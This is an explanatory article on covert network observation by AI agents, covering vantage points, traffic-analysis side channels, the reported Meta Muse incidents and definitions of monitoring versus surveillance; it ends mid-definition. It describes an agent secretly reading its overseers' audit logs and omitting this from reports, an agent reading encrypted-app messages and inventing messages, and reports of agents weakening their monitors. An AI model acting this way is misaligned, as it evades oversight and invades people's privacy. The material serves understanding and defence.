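# Covert network observation by AI agents: oversight risks and the line between monitoring and surveillance

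## What does it mean for an AI agent to observe a network covertly?

An AI agent observes a computer network covertly when it gathers information about the network, or about the people and machines on it, without the knowledge of the party being observed, the people responsible for the agent, or both. People already monitor networks and communications for many reasons. Security teams search traffic for signs of intrusion, employers check how staff use office computers, and police and intelligence services intercept communications, often in secret. All of them relied on automated filters long before AI agents existed, because there was too much data for people to read. An agent also decides, at each step, where to look next.

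Monitoring means observing a system for a stated purpose, such as security or reliability, under an identifiable authority. Surveillance means paying systematic attention to people or groups to influence, manage or control them. The two overlap, and these definitions alone are not enough to tell them apart in a given case.

### Agents, networks and vantage points

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent products and required each to have four properties rather than meet a single definition. Each had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by dividing it into smaller ones, change its surroundings through software tools, and handle incomplete instructions. For most purposes, an AI agent can be defined as a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of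 actions with software tools to complete a task.

*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as working in a loop of perception and action. The model interprets its input, selects a tool or another next step, receives the result and starts again. Every agent therefore observes as part of its work, including one that only books meetings. An agent that observes covertly may use the same tools, but it differs in what it looks at and who knows about it.

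A scheduled script also gathers information, but it runs the steps that a programmer wrote down. An agent picks its tools and intermediate steps while it runs, as Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out. They give the example of a company agent with the goal of "reducing incident response time", which may break that goal into watching alerts, comparing logs from several systems and passing anomalies to human staff. The goal mentions no logs. The agent's reading of them follows from its own plan, and whoever set the goal may learn of it only afterwards, or never. (Tang and Saadé also warn against confusing this kind of agent with its legal namesake, a person who has authority to act for another and can bind them.)

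A computer network is a set of devices that exchange data over shared links in small units called packets. Each packet has a header with delivery information, such as the destination address, and usually a body with the content. An agent's vantage point is the place from which it observes these packets, and it largely determines what the agent can learn.

*Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), an Internet standard for reporting on traffic, defines an "observation point" as a location in the network where packets can be observed, such as a single router port or a line with a probe on it. Packets that pass this point and share certain properties form a flow. Traditionally, these properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that distinguish the programs on one machine), and the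 transport protocol. A flow record adds measurements, such as the total number of bytes. One record might show that an office computer sent 40 megabytes to an outside address just after three in the morning, but it would not contain the data itself.

The standard also separates the device that produces the records from the one that collects them. An agent with access to the collector can read about traffic from many parts of a network without running software there, even long after the traffic has passed. Other vantage points are further from the wires. A log store holds the records that programs keep of their own activity. A mail or chat server holds messages. A user's screen shows text in readable form, even if it was encrypted in transit. From most of these places an agent can observe passively, meaning it gathers information without sending anything to the observed system or changing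 it.

### The parties

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its instructions and permissions. The user gives the agent tasks and receives its answers. The observed party is the person, organisation or system that the agent gathers information about. An overseer is a person or body entitled to check, correct or stop the agent, such as a security team, an auditor or a regulator. The developer makes the underlying model. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, lists Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users as Claude's "principals". The observed party need not be one of these principals.

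One organisation can fill several of these roles at once. Jeong and colleagues study a setting in which an organisation installs an assistant on the devices it manages and writes its standing instructions. The employee uses the assistant to summarise documents or tidy files. If the organisation also instructs the assistant to report on the employee, the employee is both user and observed party, while the organisation is operator, recipient of the reports and, in many workplaces, the only available overseer. In network security, by contrast, the users are a few analysts and the observed parties are everyone else.

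Roles also shift with the activity. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers who design Internet standards, notes that a server which receives a request in one exchange may start the next exchange itself, so a privacy analysis may have to treat each phase separately. For agents too, it is safer to ask who observes whom in a particular act than to assign each organisation a permanent role.

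Oversight can also be divided between companies, because many businesses configure their agents on a platform that another company supplies. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the two, and observe that neither fully controls or fully sees the other's contribution. The platform company cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, so an overseer at either company starts with incomplete information.

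### People, systems and other agents

An agent is observing people when it reads their messages, follows their browsing, or notes when they log in. Most of the law and theory of surveillance concerns this kind of observation.

An agent can also observe other systems, for example by checking whether servers respond or whether an unfamiliar device has joined the network. This data can look impersonal, but it can take little effort to turn it into data about a person. Cooper and colleagues mention a login server that receives requests for network access for a technical reason and later uses the same records to track where someone is.

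An agent may have access to systems that belong to its overseers, such as the logs that record what it does, the queue of alerts about it, and the settings that determine which of its actions need approval. It might open these for a routine reason, such as a search for error messages that covers every log on the network, and still learn something about how people supervise it.

An AI agent may also observe other AI agents. Tang and Saadé describe agents that increasingly deal with one another directly, so an observing agent can see the messages they exchange, the tools they call and the results they return. A company may set one agent to check another's work as a safety measure. Although the watched agent's own privacy may not be an obvious concern, its user's privacy is, because the agent's traffic may well include the user's documents.

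### What can remain undisclosed

Secrecy about observation comes in parts, and a party may know some of them and not others.

The most basic thing a person may not know is that observation is possible at all. Someone who does not know that an employer can read the company chat will take no precautions there. But Cooper and colleagues hold that the mere possibility of surveillance may be enough to harm a person's autonomy, since people who think that someone could be watching may censor themselves. From a general notice, people learn that observation is possible, but often not whether it is happening now. In the setting that Jeong and colleagues describe, the employee knows that the organisation has monitoring policies but does not know about the particular report that the assistant sent this afternoon.

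The observer may also be unidentified. For 21 of the 30 products they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Six use browser identifiers that resemble Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits resemble human web traffic. Only seven publish stable identifiers and address ranges that a website could verify. A website's owner may therefore see every visit in the logs without knowing that an agent made some of them.

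A person may know who the observer is but not what it collects. "We monitor the network" can mean collecting flow records or the full text of messages. Agents complicate this further because many have memory that lasts from one session to the next, so a person who knows what an agent read may still not know what it kept. Tang and Saadé list the retention of sensitive data among the risks of such memory.

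The last factor is the recipient. Jeong and colleagues distinguish internal reports, which go to a manager or compliance team within the institution, from external ones, which go to a regulator or the press. They also built a demonstration in which a doctoral student asks an assistant for a summary of outstanding tasks. The student's supervisor controls the configuration, and a hidden instruction makes the assistant forward the summary to the supervisor. The assistant also passes on a start-up's job offer that it found in the student's files, under the heading of career growth. The student had asked the assistant to read the files but did not know that the supervisor would also receive the result.

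This is an instance of agentic surveillance, an agent's passing of information about its user to a third party while it still completes the user's task. Jeong and colleagues define it formally. Let τ be the series of actions that the agent takes under its ordinary instructions, and τ* the series it takes once someone has added a surveillance instruction. The agent counts as surveillant if

- the probability that τ* includes an action which sends session data beyond the trust boundary of the user's task is at least δ, where δ is greater than zero; and
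- d(out(τ*), out(τ)) ≤ ε, where "out" is the answer that the user receives, d measures the difference between two answers, and ε is small.

The second condition explains why a user may notice nothing, since the answer looks much as it would have anyway. But neither condition requires secrecy, and an employer that had told its staff about the reports in advance could still meet both. Jeong and colleagues treat covertness as a further property with two components: a lack of meaningful prior notice, and active concealment, such as hiding the traces of tool calls or lying to the user. Concealment is much more serious, because it requires some step to keep the other party from finding out, whereas an organisation can fail to give notice through neglect. Legal definitions do not always match these. In June 2026, Jeong and colleagues wrote that evidence of agentic surveillance outside the laboratory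 had yet to surface.

### Two directions of covertness

An agent's activity may be hidden from the observed party or from the overseer, and the two raise different questions.

Observation raises a privacy question when the observed party does not know about it. Cooper and colleagues use "exclusion" for the failure to let people know what data others hold about them and take part in its handling. Someone who is unaware of a record cannot correct it, object to it or choose another channel. Secrecy may still have a good reason, since an intruder who learns of a search can change methods. The answer to the privacy question therefore depends on who is under observation, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

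Authorisation does not settle whether observation is covert either, because an agent can have permission to observe a network without the people using it being told. Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "eavesdropper" for someone who listens without the knowledge or authorisation of the person who started the communication, and call a party with at least tacit authorisation an "observer". By these definitions, an agent that a company runs on its own network would normally be an observer, even if no employee knew about it.

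When an agent observes a network without its overseer's knowledge, the concern is human control over the agent. Anthropic says that training is far from perfect, so any given version of a model could have harmful values or mistaken views, and humans need to be able to identify and correct such faults before they do damage. It therefore asks its models not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", and adds that this does not mean blind obedience. Whether unreported observation already undermines such a check is debatable, but it does leave the overseers with an incomplete account of what the agent has seen.

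The control question can arise even when nobody's privacy is at stake. Suppose an agent reads a server room's temperature logs every night without being told to and without reporting it. The logs contain no personal information, but the agent's overseers have a false idea of what it does, just as they would if the logs were more sensitive. An agent may also read private letters without the writers' knowledge, even though its overseers have approved every step. The overseers' approval does not settle the writers' complaint, and an overseer could still be unaware of what an agent was doing even if the writers had consented.

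It also matters who, if anyone, hides the observation from the overseer. If a manager deploys an agent without telling the auditors, a person made that decision and can answer for it. The agent may also start observing on its own and leave this out of its reports. Observation can even go unnoticed without anyone hiding it. Jeong and colleagues doubt that a human could realistically check every file access and outgoing message, even with complete logs. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products they examined offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit.

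### A hospital example

A hypothetical hospital illustrates these distinctions. The hospital deploys an AI agent to look for intrusions into its network. The hospital is the operator, and its security analysts are the users. A small audit group outside the security team is the overseer and can inspect the agent's instructions, read its reports and switch it off. The staff handbook states that the hospital monitors its network for security but does not mention an AI agent. The example has four variants.

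In variant A, the agent reads connection records, which show which device contacted which address, when, and how many bytes it transferred. The agent sends unusual patterns to the analysts. It has no access to the content of any communication, and the audit group knows what it reads.

In Variant B, the agent also reads the text of the staff's internal chat and e-mail. It does this on the hospital's instructions, looking for fraudulent links and stolen passwords, and reports what it finds to the analysts. The audit group knows this too. The staff have received no notice beyond the sentence in the handbook.

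The agent in variant C reads the same messages, but the hospital's managers have also instructed it to tell them which employees appear to be looking for another job. It sends them a list of names every week. The audit group has seen the instruction in the agent's configuration, but nobody has told the staff about it.

In variant D, the agent has the same task and data as in variant A and reads no staff messages. Its account also happens to have permission to open the logs where the audit group records its checks on the agent. Nobody has asked the agent to read these logs. It reads them without changing them and doesn't mention them in its reports, so it is observing the group that oversees it without that group's knowledge.

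## How can an agent observe a network without being noticed?

An agent that only reads can go unnoticed for a long time, because reading seldom changes anything in the system being observed. The traces it leaves also depend on where it observes from. Encryption usually hides less from an agent the closer it is to where people write and read their messages.

### Copied traffic

Many network switches can copy every packet that crosses one port to a second port, where a recorder stores the copies. A splitter on the cable does the same. Security teams routinely use both methods. An agent that works on the copies gets whole packets, both headers and bodies, while the originals travel on as before.

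The agent cannot read most packet bodies, though, because websites and apps now commonly use Transport Layer Security (TLS), a protocol that encrypts data between a device and the server it contacts. The agent can still see the two addresses, the time, size and direction of each packet, and often the name of the website, which many connections send unencrypted when they open. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which covers finding AI agents that a company has not approved, notes that the traffic does not show which program on a laptop opened a connection. It adds that a company's network recorders miss laptops outside the network, as well as models that run on the laptop itself and need no connection.

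Copying packets does not change them. The only traces are at the operator's end, in the switch setting that turns on copying and the disk space the copies take up.

### What encrypted traffic still gives away

Packet sizes and times can be enough to betray the topic of a conversation with a chatbot, as McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed. TLS hides content but largely preserves its length:

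size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where C is a small constant. For most traffic this gives little away. But a language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and many services send each token on as soon as it is ready. The sizes of the packets then follow the lengths of the tokens, and the gaps between them follow the speed at which the model produces text.

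McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, assumed an observer who can record a user's encrypted traffic but cannot decrypt it, such as an internet provider or another customer on a café's wireless network. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about their target topic, the legality of money laundering, and asked a chatbot each version 100 times. As background, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each asked once. They repeated this for 28 commercial models and trained three kinds of classifier to tell the topic from the background, holding back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for the test.

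McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A classifier that scores 100% can find every such conversation without a false alarm, and they put random guessing at 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Its lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models. Most of the classifiers' performance came from packet sizes, since timing alone gave average scores of only about 70%.

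Almost half the conversations in this experiment concerned money laundering. Such conversations are rare in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for 10,000 background conversations per relevant one. For the same 17 models, they projected that an observer could pick out 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms. This projection is less reliable than the measured scores because the experiment had only 11,716 background questions, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 20,000. At 1 in 20,000, there would be an average of 0.5 false alarms per relevant conversation. If a classifier found 10% of the relevant conversations, only about 17% of its alarms would then be correct (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5)). McDonald and Bar Or also recommend a conservative reading because real traffic may differ from their recordings.

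The results also predate fixes that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had made by November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each fragment of an answer. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or think is probably enough to make the attack impractical in its current form. Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

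Later work suggests that the leak extends beyond a single topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. From the traffic alone, their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time (chance would be 10%) and the type of question, such as code generation or summarising, 76.7% of the time (chance would be about 17%, as there were six types). However, they ran open models on their own server, and the classifier chose only among models and question types it had been trained on. Much real traffic would fit none of these. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a slower method: an observer works out which AI agents a person uses and, over time, infers personal attributes from that pattern.

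An agent with only a copy of the hospital's network traffic could not read a nurse's question to a chatbot, but it might still infer the topic using a classifier trained to do so.

### Connection records and server logs

Encryption hides almost nothing in connection records, because they never held any content. Their totals are too coarse for an attack like Whisper Leak, which needs the size of each packet. But the records are small, so organisations can keep them for months. An agent can search them for habits, such as when a device is usually in use, which outside services it contacts and which two machines exchange data every night. The search doesn't involve the observed devices, so any trace would be an entry at the collector showing that the agent's account ran a query.

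Server logs hold more because the server must decrypt a TLS request to answer it. It may then log the account name, the page requested, the search terms or an error message containing a fragment of the content. Encrypting the disk protects the log from a thief but not from an agent whose account has permission to open it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys, so the server never has the text of a message and its logs can show at most that the message passed and when.

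Reading a log does not normally change its contents, and whether the system records the reading depends on how an administrator has configured it. Many systems record logins and changes by default but record reads only if someone turns that on, because reads are so frequent that the records would soon outgrow the data. In variant D of the hospital example, only a separate record of who opened which file would reveal the agent's activity.

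### Sensors on the device

A sensor is a program that runs on the observed machine and reports what happens there. Companies install sensors to look for malicious software. Canale and Soulis built a Windows sensor, Agent Detector, that looks for unapproved AI agents once an hour. It checks which process contacts which AI service, whether that process also runs commands, what configuration files are present, what the user has installed, and Windows's records of what has run. A recorder on the network could not collect most of this information.

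By design, Agent Detector never reads content. Another sensor with the same privileges could read it even when TLS protects the connection, because programs on the device handle data before encrypting it and after decrypting it.

Agent Detector can miss agents that are active only between its scans. In a test on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, it found every agent in most of the five runs. In a separate experiment, an agent worked only now and then, and Agent Detector caught it in about one scan in three. An agent that used similar sensors to watch staff would also miss activity between scans.

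A sensor leaves more traces than a network recorder because it has files, runs on a schedule and uses processor time. Few users would notice, however. A scan by Agent Detector, for example, takes about 154 milliseconds. This makes it important that Agent Detector shows the user a notice when it finds an agent and waits for an acknowledgement. Canale and Soulis contrast this approach with silent observation.

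An AI agent that observes a network from a laptop leaves similar traces, including a list of its tools in the user's profile and the commands it runs. These traces can be faint, since a home-made agent may be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer. An agent that runs in the cloud leaves no traces on the laptop.

### Permissions on a phone or computer

An agent can also access people's messages without a special sensor, through permissions that the operating system offers to any app. Apps can ask to read notifications, take screenshots, open files or use the accessibility functions, which let software operate a device for people with disabilities.

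Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is an example of how an agent can observe without being noticed. It runs on a virtual machine, a software emulation of a computer, in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In November, Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta staff, and The Straits Times ran it as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee wrote that Muse, on her personal phone, had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she added. A colleague replied that he had found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default.

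Reuters shared this description with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three systems.

- On an Android phone, Muse took the text from the phone's notifications.
- On a Mac, it used the accessibility and screenshot tools. Shivam, in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, describes how it navigated to Signal, captured the conversation on the screen and extracted the words.
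- On an iPhone, the same requests failed.

In both successful tests, Muse bypassed Meta's "Connector" tool, where users choose which apps to link, and relied on permissions from its initial setup.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) includes Meta's fuller reply. Android users must opt in to notification access, which many kinds of app can request, and Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm this in the settings. Meta also said that its staff and the public use different versions of Muse. Google likewise said that Android users must grant notification access deliberately.

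The employees' account of a default permission is hard to reconcile with Meta's account of an opt-in, though the difference between versions might explain part of the discrepancy. Consent is in question under either account, because a person can knowingly let an agent read notifications, perhaps so that it can help with appointments, without realising that these include messages from an encrypted app. The employee's sister had given no permission at all, and nothing in Signal would have shown her that an agent was reading her messages.

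The tests showed that Muse could read the messages by this route, which makes the employee's report more credible. But they did not reproduce the unprompted reading she described, because the testers told Muse to read the messages. Other posts in the investigation are weaker evidence of observation. One employee received bank balances that were not his, and Reuters could not establish whether they belonged to another user or Muse had made them up. Ma reports that these stray messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Meta's staff received a more tentative explanation. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘An extreme privacy violation’: Meta staff flag Muse agent mishaps* that a member of the team behind Muse said built-in prompts pushed it to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response.

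Muse picked up Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. The sender's phone encrypts a message, Signal's servers pass it on without being able to read it, and the recipient's phone decrypts it. Muse picked up the decrypted text from a notification or the screen, so it needed neither the keys nor access to the servers. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* also notes that the findings gave no sign of a broken cipher.

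End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, but it cannot control what other software on those devices does with the decrypted text. According to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), an assistant that reads the screen may make the text available to a local database or a remote server. The copy can outlast the original. Microsoft's Recall, which takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the text in a searchable database, could keep messages that their senders had set to disappear. Signal and Apple have since restricted some of these forms of access.

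Such access leaves a trace in the device's settings, which list the agent's permission to read notifications or record the screen but don't show which messages it has read.

### Why the observed party rarely notices

Security software on an observed system detects activity through events such as connection attempts, failed logins and changed files. An agent that probes a server to see which services respond causes such events, which the server can log. If the agent instead reads copied traffic or stored records, it causes no events on the observed system, so there is nothing to log there.

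An observer usually gives itself away by acting on the information it collects. The Meta employee learned that Muse had read her sister's message because Muse sent her a reminder. Without the reminder, she would have had little reason to check her phone's settings.

The operator is better placed to notice a passive agent than the people it observes. The agent needs an account, permissions and a connection to its vantage point, and each of these may leave a record. The software that runs the agent may also store every tool call it makes. The agent also has to send what it reads to a language model. If another company hosts the model, that traffic crosses the operator's network, and the provider charges more as the amount of text grows.

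Even when encrypted, this traffic can show roughly what an agent is doing. *ANT* (2026), a collection of recordings of agents at work, shows bursts of traffic near the start of each step, when the agent consults its model or calls a tool. It proposes that organisations use such patterns to check on agents without reading users' content. Pouryousef and colleagues had teams of agents work on ten kinds of task and could identify the kind from their traffic with up to 90.7% accuracy. Tasks remained detectable when they observed only one member of the team. The inference that threatens the privacy of chatbot users could also help an overseer who has no access to an agent's internal records.

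An agent can escape detection, whether or not this is intended. A model on the operator's own machine needs no outside connection. If there is a connection, many services may share the same addresses, and Canale and Soulis could attribute it to an AI provider only for the one to five minutes that Windows stored the provider's name. Records help only if somebody looks at them and the agent cannot change them. The Straits Times notes that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have occasionally weakened systems designed to monitor them, so an access record that the agent has no permission to edit is more reliable than one in its own files.

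In variant D, the hospital might well have such a record. The audit group would find the agent's visits if it checked who had been reading its logs, but it may not think to check because it sees itself as the observer.

### What a language model adds to rules

Intrusion detection is much older than language models. Rule-based systems compare traffic or log entries with predefined patterns, such as a known malicious address, a certain sequence of bytes or more than twenty failed logins in a minute. Other systems learn what is statistically normal for a network and report departures from it. Both are fast and inexpensive to run, and a fixed rule always gives the same result for the same input. But both are poor at detecting warning signs that depend on what a message means.

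Suppose an e-mail asks a clerk in the hospital's finance office to change a supplier's bank details before Friday. It has no attachment or suspicious link, so it may not match any rule. A language model can recognise an urgent request to redirect a payment as a common form of fraud, even if the wording is new.

A model can also connect facts stored in different systems. For example, a pharmacist might write in the staff chat one afternoon that she has lost her phone, and at two the next morning her account might log in from a new device and open 300 patient files. A rule that flagged such logins would produce many false alarms, because people do buy new devices and work at night. Together with the chat message, though, the login looks like theft. An agent that sees the login can decide to search the chat, while a fixed rule does so only if its writer foresaw the connection. If the agent has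 permission, it can also lock the account, but then it is no longer a passive observer.

However, a model cannot recover information that is unavailable from where it observes the network. Canale and Soulis argue that every AI agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program communicating with a service unrelated to AI. For instance, a developer's tool that downloads software also holds a connection open and runs commands. In their test, two rules based on such behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Agent Detector flagged none because it also identified the service at the other end of the connection. A language model given only the behavioural data would have no better basis than the rules for telling agents from their twins.

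Unlike simple rules, a model that reads content may mistake instructions planted by an observed party for instructions from its operator. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, an intruder could leave a note in a log telling the agent to ignore a certain address. Because of this risk, and because models make mistakes, it is sensible to let rules handle what they can and pass only unclear cases to a model.

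A language model is also easier to repurpose than a rule-based filter. To turn a rule-based fraud filter into a tool that lists employees who want to leave, as in variant C, a programmer would have to work out what job-hunting looks like in thousands of messages. With a language model, the manager can do this by changing one sentence in the instructions.

### The cost of reading everything

Suppose the hospital in variant B has 1,000 employees who each send 100 e-mails and chat messages a day, averaging 500 characters per message. That makes 100,000 messages and 50 million characters. At 4.52 characters per token, the average that McDonald and Bar Or used, the agent would have to read roughly 11.1 million tokens a day.

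Providers charge separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in October 2025, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens at launch. Prices change often, but the estimated cost scales with them. Suppose also that the agent reads the messages in batches of 50, with 500 tokens of instructions per batch, and writes a 20-token verdict on each message.

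| Item | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the messages | 11.1 million | $11.10 |
| Reading the instructions, 2,000 times | 1 million | $1.00 |
| Writing the verdicts | 2 million | $10.00 |
| Total | 14.1 million | $22.10 |

This comes to about two cents per employee per day, or about $5,500 for the whole hospital over 250 working days. A model ten times as expensive would cost 22 cents per employee per day. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 278 hours to read one day's messages, so the hospital would need about 35 people reading full time.

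Following up on messages costs more than reading them. If the agent flags one message in a hundred and reads 50,000 tokens of other records to investigate each one, that adds 50 million input tokens, or $50, a day. If an analyst then spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 flagged messages, the hospital needs 33 hours of analysts' time every day. A hospital that wanted to save money would cut back on these checks long before it had reason to have the agent read fewer messages.

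## What separates monitoring from surveillance?

The hospital in variant B can have an agent read every staff message for about $22 a day, and producing variant C's list of job-seekers would cost little more. The agent reads the same messages from the same vantage point in both variants, so neither the technique nor the data explains why B might pass as security work and C would not. Scholars and engineers have drawn the line between monitoring and surveillance in several places, and they disagree on whether calling something surveillance implies that it is wrong.

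### Attention to personal details

The sociologist David Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" that aims to influence, manage, protect or direct people. A nurse who glances once at a colleague's screen does not meet this definition, because her attention is neither systematic nor routine. An engineer's hourly checks of a server room's temperature do not meet it either, because the readings contain no personal details.

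The definition is very wide because it includes protection. Under it, an agent that reads e-mail to protect staff from fraud carries out surveillance, even if nobody wants to influence the staff. In an essay that applies the term to Google, Lyon gives a common wording that mentions only control, influence or management. This narrower wording is more useful for separating surveillance from monitoring, since the wider one covers almost any security work that involves people's data.

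Lyon describes monitoring, like surveillance, as observation, often with a sense of regular checking and reporting over time. An employer can monitor workers or the workplace for reasons such as safety. He notes that writers on work often use the two words interchangeably, but those who choose "surveillance" tend to ask about power and resistance, while others mainly ask whether the monitoring is effective. He also separates surveillance from spying, which implies secrecy, and from supervision, which includes directing the work. An agent that reads staff messages and then reassigns tasks would both observe and supervise.

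Roger Clarke, an Australian computing consultant, defines surveillance more broadly, as the "systematic investigation or monitoring" of what one or more people do or communicate (Clarke, 1988). Its main purpose is generally to collect information about them, but it may also be meant to deter a whole population from certain activities. By this definition, systematic monitoring of people is surveillance whatever its purpose. Clarke coined "dataveillance" for surveillance that works through systems of personal data. The observer follows the records a person leaves behind, such as tax returns or card payments, without needing to follow the person. An agent that searches server logs for one employee's activity is carrying out dataveillance.

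Clarke also distinguishes personal surveillance, which concerns an identified individual and usually has a specific reason, from mass surveillance, which examines a group to find members of interest. Variants B and C fit the definition of mass surveillance, because the agent reads everyone's messages to find a few. Clarke considers mass surveillance far more dangerous when it relies on data systems. It is arbitrary for each person in the group, since the organisation had no reason to suspect that person.

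### Wiretapping and pervasive monitoring

Engineers have needed narrower terms. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards, once had to decide whether to build wiretapping features into them, and it declined. To explain the decision, the IETF (2000) defined wiretapping as the delivery to a third party of information that one party sends to another, under four conditions:

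- the sender does not know about the third party;
- none of the recipients knows about the delivery;
- the sender normally expects that only the recipients, or parties bound to confidentiality, will see the information;
- the third party deliberately targets the transmission because the sender or the recipient is of interest.

Secrecy is therefore part of the definition. If a recipient knows that an employer receives a copy of each message, there is no wiretap, even if the sender objects. Targeting is also part of it. Random monitoring of a large population is not wiretapping unless the observer then filters the results for information about a smaller group, and this kind of filtering is much of what an observing agent does. Wiretapping does not require access to the content of messages. Secretly tracing calls through a telephone company's accounting logs counts, because callers expect the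 company to keep those logs confidential. The lack of content in variant A's connection records therefore does not make them harmless.

*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) records a later consensus of the same organisation. It defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and "often covert" surveillance through intrusive gathering of content or of metadata, such as packet headers. Pervasive monitoring is distinguished by being indiscriminate and very large in scale. The definition therefore centres on untargeted collection, which the wiretapping policy had left out, and does not require secrecy.

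Farrell and Tschofenig use "attack" to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the communicating parties without their agreement. The observer's motive is irrelevant, because a government, a company and a criminal can all use the same technique, and a protocol cannot block one while admitting another. But they accept that network managers need to monitor packets and that spam filters need to see the content of mail. They write that such monitoring may fit their definition of pervasive monitoring without being part of an attack.

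This exception is hard to explain if motive is irrelevant. It makes more sense if the test is whether the parties agree, since most people who receive e-mail want someone to filter out the spam. The answer for variant B would then depend on whether the hospital's staff, and the people who write to them, would want an agent to read their messages for signs of fraud.

### Norms of a context

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) says that protecting privacy means the gathering and spreading of information must suit the context and follow its norms. A context is a sphere of social life such as medicine, education or friendship. The theory's elements include roles and principles (Nissenbaum, 2007). To describe a flow of information, one asks who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it passes, for example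 in confidence or under a legal duty. Changing any one of these can break a norm even if the information stays the same.

Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates the theory with medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary. Variant C involves a different kind of breach. Suppose a pharmacist tells a colleague in the staff chat that she has a job interview on Thursday, which is an ordinary thing to tell a colleague. When the agent reports it to her managers, the information is the same, but it has a new recipient, and she never agreed to its being passed on.

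The theory of contextual integrity works best where people share a settled norm. There may be no norm yet for AI agents that read staff chats, or managers and staff may have different ones. If enough employers adopted the practice, it could also come to seem normal and so be more likely to pass a test based on existing norms. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses another difficulty, which is that raw data such as bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning and may therefore escape the norms. A single connection record also looks meaningless, but an agent could find meaning in a month of such records by comparing them with the staff rota.

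### Is surveillance wrong by definition?

Lyon acknowledges that the word "surveillance" has carried a strong negative sense since the mid-twentieth century, but he does not think it has to. People can also watch over others to protect them from disease or crime.

Clarke likewise rejects the idea that surveillance is evil in itself. But he calls dataveillance "by its very nature, intrusive and threatening", and concludes that organisations should have to justify it. The IETF refused to take a moral position on wiretapping, partly because its participants disagreed and partly because nobody can tell from network traffic whether an act is moral. Farrell and Tschofenig use "attack" only for a technical effect on the people communicating, not as a condemnation.

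Nissenbaum argues that public surveillance violates a right to privacy and "constitutes injustice and even tyranny". Her reason is that it breaks the norms of a context, so observation that respected those norms would not be wrong for that reason.

Clarke's position seems the most practical for AI agents. If surveillance were wrong by definition, an operator could defend itself by using another word. Lyon mentions former FBI director James Comey, who answered the charge that the bureau had spied on Donald Trump's election campaign by saying of its electronic surveillance, "I have never thought of that as spying." If calling something surveillance created no need to justify it, an operator would owe nobody an explanation. Under Clarke's view, people can agree that something is surveillance and still argue about whether it is justified. It also puts the burden of proof on the operator, which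 knows far more than the observed party about what the agent does.

### A formal definition for AI agents

Jeong and colleagues define agentic surveillance without asking whether it is justified. In their notation, slightly simplified, an agent A is surveillant if

Pr[∃ a* ∈ τ* : a* ⊨ Exf] ≥ δ and d(out(τ*), out(τ)) ≤ ε,

where τ ~ A(π_U; π_S) and τ* ~ A(π_U; π_S ⊕ π_S*).

Here τ and τ* are the agent's actions without and with the surveillance instruction, out gives the user's answer, and d measures how far two answers differ. The lowest probability that counts is δ, and the largest difference that still counts as small is ε. The other symbols show where the instruction enters and what counts as a report:

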